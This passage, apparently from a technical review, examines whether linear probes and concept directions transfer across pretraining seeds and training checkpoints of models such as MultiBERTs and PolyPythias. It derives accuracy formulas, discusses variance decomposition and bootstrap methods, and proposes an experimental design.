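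Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than switching off all the others. This is hard to accept as stated, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons and a model should hardly function without them. The comparison may have used only a sample of the others.

### Similar organisation across seeds

Other studies find that models trained from different seeds organise their layers in similar ways, which is weaker evidence about directions. Cheng and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of a model with one another. Nearly all the layers resembled each other early in training, but they later separated into groups. They repeated the first 10 billion tokens of training with three seeds and found that the maps of layer similarity were highly correlated across seeds.

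Such a map shows, for example, that layer 5 resembles layer 6 more than layer 12. The method never compares one seed's activations with another's, so two models could have identical maps even if they represented different information. The test also covered only one point in training, so it can't show whether the maps became more or less alike as training went on. The seeds were probably not fully independent either, because the models had already been through the symbolic stage and kept most of their weights from it. Only the weights specific to the vocabulary seem to have been newly initialized.

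Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed a 3-million-parameter model across four seeds, each with different initial weights and data order. For each token in its context, they estimated how small changes to each of the 16 attention heads would affect the prediction, then projected the resulting 16 numbers per token onto a two-dimensional map. Tokens with similar roles, such as the ends of words or repeated phrases, ended up in similar parts of the map in all four seeds, and the maps developed in similar ways.

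In the seed that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, a single dimension accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The early map barely separated different kinds of token. Maps that consist almost entirely of one dimension will look alike whatever the models have learned, so the similarity of the later, more detailed maps is better evidence of convergence. However, they compared the seeds by eye and did not measure whether the similarity increased.

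### Does agreement rise, fall or depend on the concept?

The results conflict less once "early" is defined. Before about step 1,000, seeds can agree closely because their predictions and activations are still simple. That agreement shouldn't count as evidence that early concept directions are reproducible, because most of the concepts haven't developed yet. From step 10,000, when many concepts are in place, there is some evidence that agreement between seeds slowly improves. The outputs of larger models reconverge, and so do their activations as measured by RSA, but the Procrustes score and the agreement on answers don't improve over the same period.

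Reproducibility is therefore unlikely to increase steadily from the start of training in most cases. Outputs agree across seeds early on and then diverge until step 2,000, but agreement later recovers in larger models. The explanation that best fits these results is that reproducibility depends on the concept and the size of the model. A concept's direction plausibly becomes reproducible only after the models have learned the concept, and models learn different concepts at very different times. In MultiBERTs, part-of-speech scores were close to their final values by step 10,000, while sentiment scores were still improving after step 100,000. The size trend suggests that models larger than 410M may agree more closely late in training, although none of these studies compares aligned concept directions at any size.

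Researchers could test this directly with PolyPythias by aligning each pair of seeds at every checkpoint and following the cosine for each concept through training. They would also need to correct for estimation noise, which tends to be greatest early on. If, for example, the aligned cosine for sentiment rose from 0.4 at step 5,000 to 0.7 at the end, while the reliability $\rho$ of each direction rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the corrected cosines would be 0.80 and 0.78. Better estimates would then explain the whole apparent improvement.

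## How much of the variation in probe transfer comes from the seed?

No published study appears to have moved probes across both seeds and checkpoints and measured how much each contributes to the variation in their scores. The angles measured so far suggest that, in raw coordinates, a probe moved to another seed should score close to chance for almost every pair of seeds, so changing the seed greatly lowers the average score but adds little variance. After a rotation, scores between seeds should be much higher and may vary more.

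### From angle to accuracy

Suppose that two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds in the target model's activations. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are $\delta$ apart. The target's own concept direction runs from one centre to the other, and the transferred probe reads the activations along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to it. Along the probe's direction, the centres are only $\delta\cos\theta$ apart, while each cloud still has a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold lies halfway between the centres, so the accuracy is

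$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\delta = 4$, some of the cosines from earlier sections translate as follows:

| Cosine | Where it comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's own direction | 98% |
| 0.72 | Average axis, early and late checkpoints of one Pythia-70M run | 93% |
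| 0.3 | First usable and final persona vectors in OLMo-3 7B | 73% |
| 0.036 | One standard deviation from zero for random directions at width 768 | 53% |

These accuracies are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. Accuracy falls slowly at first, by about 5 percentage points over the first 44 degrees, and then by about 20 points over the next 29.

Real activations spread unequally. If $\mu$ is the vector between the centres, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each class and $w$ is the probe's direction, the accuracy becomes

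$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

When the spread differs between dimensions, the probe's accuracy depends on which dimensions its direction tilts toward, as well as on its angle to the model's own direction. At a cosine of 0.72, accuracy falls from 93% to 66% if the rest of the probe's direction lies along a dimension with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. If that dimension has a standard deviation of 0.2, accuracy is about 98%, which matches what the model's own direction achieved when the spread was equal.

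The formula also assumes a new threshold for each target. A probe used unchanged keeps its old one, which will be wrong if the average activation has shifted. If the old threshold is $k$ standard deviations from the new midpoint, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta\cos\theta}{2}+k\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\delta\cos\theta}{2}-k\right)\right].$$

For a cosine of 0.72 and $k = 2$, this is 64%. Even the target's own direction would get only 75% with such a threshold. Reporting AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, can separate the two problems because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

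### A low average is not a large variance

If directions from different seeds are random relative to each other at width 768, accuracies in the equal-spread example would average 50%, and 95% of pairs of seeds would score between 44% and 56%. Between checkpoints of the same run, cosines from 0.3 to 1 would give accuracies from 73% to 98%. Accuracy would therefore vary more across checkpoints than across seeds, even though changing the seed lowers it far more.

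A transfer score can vary for at least seven reasons:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Source seed | Probes from one run transfer well to most other runs |
| Target seed | One run separates the classes poorly, so every probe does badly on it |
| Pairing of seeds | Two runs match better than their average scores with other runs would predict |
| Source checkpoint | Probes from early checkpoints transfer worse |
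| Target checkpoint | Late checkpoints separate the classes more clearly |
| Probe training sample | A different set of labelled reviews gives a different direction |
| Test examples | Some sets of reviews are easier than others |

The effects of seed and checkpoint can also combine, for example if early probes transfer badly in some runs but not in others. The variance components should describe how scores vary around an average, so the drop in the average when a probe is tested outside its own run should be reported separately.

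The following accuracies, in per cent, are invented to show the difference. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after a rotation aligns the two models:

| | Target seed 0 | Target seed 1 | Target seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source seed 0 | 97 / 97 | 51 / 92 | 49 / 78 |
| Source seed 1 | 50 / 88 | 98 / 98 | 52 / 78 |
| Source seed 2 | 48 / 91 | 50 / 89 | 96 / 96 |

Before alignment, the six transfers between different seeds average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 1,000 test reviews, the choice of reviews alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so these results show no sign that any seed transfers better than another. But the average is 47 points lower than for probes used on the models they were trained on.

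Alignment makes transfer between seeds far more successful, raising the average score to 86%. It also raises the standard deviation to 6.4 points, which makes the variance about 20 times as large. Most of that variance comes from target seed 2, on which the probes from both other seeds score 78%. A researcher who reported only the variance due to seeds would miss the improvement and conclude that alignment had made the seed matter more.

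Source seed 2 has the highest average after alignment, 90%, but only because its probe is never transferred to the difficult target, which is its own model. Fitting source and target effects together removes this advantage and puts source seed 2 in the middle of the sources. The pairing of source and target accounts for the remaining one point per cell.

### Resampling seeds and examples

The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with MultiBERTs, handles several of these sources of variation at once. Imagine a table with one row per pretraining seed and one column per test example, where each cell records how well that model did on that example. The method draws rows at random with replacement, until it has as many as before, and separately does the same with columns. It then averages the resulting table:

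$$\hat\theta^* = \frac{1}{n_s n_x}\sum_{i,j}\ell(x_i^*, s_j^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the score in a cell, $n_s$ is the number of seeds, $n_x$ is the number of examples, and stars mark the random draws. Repeating this many times shows how much the average would vary with other seeds and other examples. Drawing individual cells would understate the uncertainty, because an unusual seed affects its whole row and a hard example its whole column. If there are several fine-tuning runs per pretraining seed, the method averages over them first.

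Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on gender bias. They trained a small classifier on top of each frozen MultiBERTs model to decide which person a pronoun refers to, then tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the classifier's preferences and each occupation's gender balance in US employment statistics. Accuracy was similar for all 25 seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

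They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar pronouns. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261. They drew the same seeds for the original and treated models so that they could compare each treated model with its own original, and the reduction was clear ($p = 0.001$).

Next they trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. Average bias was lower still, at 0.192 compared with 0.256 for the models that had received the extra steps. These models had no natural partners, so the researchers drew the two sets of seeds independently. The strength of the evidence depended on what they resampled:

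| Resampled | Estimated change in bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have made an uncertain difference look convincing. The same could happen in a study of probe transfer that tested many pairs of models on one small set of reviews.

The case study also includes a direct estimate of how much the pretraining seed matters. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers per seed and averaged their bias scores, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11 across seeds. Averaging random groups of five classifiers, regardless of seed, gave 0.45 ± 0.05. If these ranges are standard deviations, individual classifiers must have varied by about $0.05\sqrt5$, or 0.11. Averaging classifiers from the same seed therefore removed almost none of the variation, so nearly all of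 it came from pretraining, though rounding in the published figures means the share could be as low as two-thirds. Although they have two layers, these classifiers resemble probes retrained on each model, so the estimate does not measure how well a single probe transfers between models.

### Ten seeds are not 45 observations

Ten seeds make 45 pairs, but each seed appears in nine of them. Suppose that the score for a pair is an overall mean plus an effect for each seed, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and an effect specific to the pair, with variance $\sigma_h^2$. In the average over all pairs of $n$ seeds, each seed's effect has a weight of $2/n$, so

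$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{4\sigma_g^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_h^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

With ten seeds, the variance of the mean over all 45 pairs is $0.4\,\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_h^2/45$, where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the seed effects and $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance specific to pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give $(2\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2)/45$ instead. If all the variation comes from seed effects, the second formula gives one ninth of the correct variance and one third of the correct standard error. The two formulas agree only if all the variation is specific to pairs.

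Estimating a variance takes even more seeds than estimating an average. If seed effects follow a normal distribution, the sample variance $s^2$ from $n$ seeds satisfies

$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}.$$

This gives the following 95% intervals for the true standard deviation, as multiples of the estimate:

| Seeds | Available for | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Each factor in the extra 160M PolyPythias runs | 0.57 | 3.73 |
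| 5 | MultiBERTs runs with checkpoints | 0.60 | 2.87 |
| 10 | PolyPythias, per size | 0.69 | 1.83 |
| 25 | Finished MultiBERTs | 0.78 | 1.39 |

With five seeds, an estimated standard deviation of 4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.4 to 11.5 points. MultiBERTs could easily show that raw transfer between seeds fails on average, but it would provide little evidence about whether some seeds transfer much better than others during training.

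### What studies of scores have found

The closest published decomposition of variation compares pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues pretrained the 340-million-parameter BERT-large model from five seeds. They fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times on each of two tasks, sentence similarity and pronoun resolution. For each task, they measured accuracy and the correlation with occupational gender statistics.

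They summarised the results with an F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining seeds with the variance among fine-tuning runs from the same seed. With 20 runs per seed, a standard F statistic implies that pretraining accounts for a share of about $(F-1)/(F+19)$ of the variance in individual runs:

| Score | F | Implied share from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 5.66 | 19% |
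| Sentence similarity, gender correlation | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronoun resolution, accuracy | 48.98 | 71% |
| Pronoun resolution, gender correlation | 7.91 | 26% |

These shares are rough because there were only five pretraining seeds, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that the usual assumptions behind an F test probably don't hold. Pretraining's share was highest for accuracy, the score that varied least. It explained most of the variation in accuracy, but the differences hardly matter because all 100 pronoun models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Gender correlations in the same models ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

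The pretraining seed seems to have mattered more for gender bias in MultiBERTs, where the encoder stayed frozen. Fine-tuning can change the representation and add its own variation, which could explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and classifiers. The MultiBERTs result is more relevant to an auditor who trains a probe on frozen activations.

Sellam and colleagues also compared the predictions of fine-tuned MultiBERTs example by example. On the Stanford film reviews, two models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds agreed 97.1% of the time, and models that also differed in pretraining seed agreed 95.6%. On inference problems designed to defeat simple shortcuts, agreement was 88.3% with the same pretraining seed and 81.9% with different ones. In both cases, fine-tuning alone would produce about two-thirds of the disagreement between models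 with different pretraining seeds.

There is less evidence comparing seeds with checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models of about a billion parameters with different initial weights and ten more with different data orders. They averaged each run's benchmark scores over its last checkpoints, then measured how much these averages varied between runs. Across benchmarks, this variation correlated strongly with how much scores fluctuated between the last checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

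This result helps developers who can't afford to train a model ten times, because they can use fluctuations late in one run to predict which benchmarks will be noisy across seeds. But a high correlation doesn't show which kind of variation is larger. Fluctuation between late checkpoints also differs from the long-term drift that matters for a probe trained on an early checkpoint.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, relied mostly on variation between checkpoints. They tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves later training on ordinary text. They averaged the gain over checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000 and called it stable if the average exceeded the standard deviation across those checkpoints. For their 3-billion-parameter model on one data mixture, the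 average gain on ten benchmarks was 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A gain that is stable in this sense could still be due to the seed. If one run starts from favourable weights, it may stay ahead at every checkpoint, and the standard deviation across checkpoints will be small. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated this one comparison with three seeds, but with so few seeds the interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.28 times the estimate. In their results, checkpoint variation also depended heavily on what the test measured. On a grammar benchmark, the difference between models with and without the bracket warm-up had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points for semantic items and 0.9 for syntax.

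Sellam and colleagues compared five seeds at one million steps with the same five seeds at two million. Accuracy on an inference task rose from 83.7% to 84.4% ($p < 0.001$). The ranges of estimates at the two checkpoints overlapped heavily, but the difference was almost always positive because a resample that raised the estimate for one checkpoint also raised it for the other. On two smaller tasks, the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

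### Why scores don't predict directions

We can't infer from these studies how well a probe transfers, because they measure the accuracy of retrained probes. That accuracy is $\Phi(\delta/2)$, which depends only on how well the model separates the classes, while transfer also depends on $\cos\theta$. If $\delta$ ranges from 3.8 to 4.2 between seeds, retrained probes will score between 97.1% and 98.2%, whether the seeds' directions are identical or perpendicular.

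Two models can have identical scores but different raw directions, as when one is a rotated copy of the other. The fine-tuned MultiBERTs that agreed on 95.6% of film reviews came from seeds whose sentiment subspaces were more than 80 degrees apart. Scores can also vary while directions stay fixed, for instance if the classes move apart along the same line during training.

### How labels affect retrained probes

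Part of the variation in any transfer score comes from the labelled examples used to train the probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much labels matter by training probes on 20 released base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with between 32 and a million labels. Their measure of error was $E = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$, so 0.5 is chance. For judging whether statements were true, with a probe that reads every layer and token, the errors on the seven Qwen2.5 models roughly followed

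$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt N}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $D$ is the number of labels, and $B$ is 3,400. $E(N)$ is the lowest error reachable by adding labels. With a million labels, the measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

Larger models also needed fewer labels. In separate fits for each model, the 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance from chance to its lowest error, and the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240. The smallest model would have an error of about 0.46 with 1,000 labels and 0.20 with 100,000. All PolyPythias models have fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, so with a difficult concept and few labels, every probe could be near chance even on the model it was trained on. Easier concepts should need fewer labels. So should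 a simple linear probe at one token, which approached its own lowest error with fewer labels in every model family.

Wu and Wei compared finished models rather than checkpoints of one run. Later checkpoints may resemble larger models in this respect, but that is only a guess. If they do, and every checkpoint gets the same number of labels, probes on early checkpoints will be further from their best possible score than probes on later ones. Some of the difference between checkpoints would then come from having too few labels. Training probes with several numbers of labels at each checkpoint would show how much.

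The result is encouraging for auditors of large models, because a few hundred new labels may get them close to a good probe after a developer retrains from scratch. If the concept is easy to label, then, finding a rotation may not be worth the effort.

### Two unstable runs

Including or excluding two PolyPythias runs could change the answer at 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy on four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. They found only seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, the two runs with loss spikes.

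The problems began well before accuracy fell. van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, then fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order. Seeds 3 and 4 entered the third state early, skipped the fourth, and later went back to a state they had already left. Leaving out only the final checkpoints of these two seeds would therefore still keep some unusual ones.

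They also predicted each run's average standardised accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 at 410M. The published values for each seed, which appear to be these predictions, are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Seed 4 accounts for about 80% of the total squared deviation from the mean. Removing seeds 3 and 4 would cut the variance by more than 95%.

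Nobody has shown that these runs also have unusual concept directions. If they separate the classes poorly, every probe will transfer poorly to them, as with seed 2 in the invented table. At least one of them appears in 17 of the 45 pairs, so a study should report results with and without them. The interval for a standard deviation also assumes that seed effects are normally distributed, which is doubtful if one seed accounts for most of the variance.

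### How to measure transfer across seeds and checkpoints

The models needed for a direct measurement are already public. A manageable version would use four checkpoints per run, spaced so that each gap is roughly four or five times as long as the one before:

| | MultiBERTs | PolyPythias, 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 5 | 10 |
| Steps | 20k, 100k, 400k, 2M | 2k, 8k, 32k, 143k |
| Models | 20 | 40 |
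| Transfers within a run | 60 | 120 |
| Transfers between seeds at the same step | 80 | 360 |
| Transfers that change both | 240 | 1,080 |

These counts include transfers from A to B and from B to A separately. Applying a linear probe to stored activations takes little computation, so hundreds of transfers per concept are practical. Sentiment, topic and a distinction between two parts of speech would be suitable concepts, because both families learn them at different times. The 20 other finished MultiBERTs would improve the estimate of variation between seeds at the end of training.

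Researchers should divide the texts into separate sets for fitting the rotation, training the probes, choosing thresholds and testing. The rotation set should contain ordinary text. They should train each probe at a fixed layer on several random samples of labelled examples, using both the difference of means and logistic regression. Each transfer should be scored three times, first in raw coordinates with the old threshold, then with a new threshold, and finally after rotation. Researchers should also rotate between checkpoints of the same run, because the comparison would favour the seeds if only they were aligned.

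Several controls would help explain a low or high score:

- A probe trained on the target model shows the best score available there.
- A second probe trained on different examples from the source model shows how much of the loss comes from estimation noise.
- Shifting the average activation without rotating shows how much of the gain comes from the means alone.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels, and rotations fitted to mismatched texts, show what chance would give.

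The analysis should first compare the averages for the three kinds of transfer in the table with the results for probes used on their own models, and then estimate the variance components. It can treat only the seeds as random draws, because someone chose the checkpoints. A Multi-Bootstrap should draw each seed together with all its checkpoints and use it as both a source and a target. If it draws the same seed twice, it shouldn't count the copies as a pair of different seeds, because transfer between them would look perfect.

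The six extra 160M runs can separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order. If the symmetry argument is right, probes should transfer at chance in raw coordinates between runs with the same data order but different initial weights. They should transfer better between runs with the same initial weights but different data, at least early in training. Comparing MultiBERTs with EarlyBERTs at steps 20,000 and 40,000 would provide a second test. Four runs per factor are probably enough to detect such a difference in average transfer, but they aren't enough to compare variances, because the two standard deviations would have to differ by a factor of about four to be distinguishable from chance.

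The 20 public models from Heineman and colleagues could fill that gap. They include ten runs for each factor and, at about a billion parameters each, are more than twice the size of the largest PolyPythias model.

The most useful comparison for an auditor would apply two aligned probes to the same finished model, one from an early checkpoint of that model's own run and one from the finished model of a different seed. The probe from the other seed might do better, judging by the one pair of Pythia-70M checkpoints that McCann tested.
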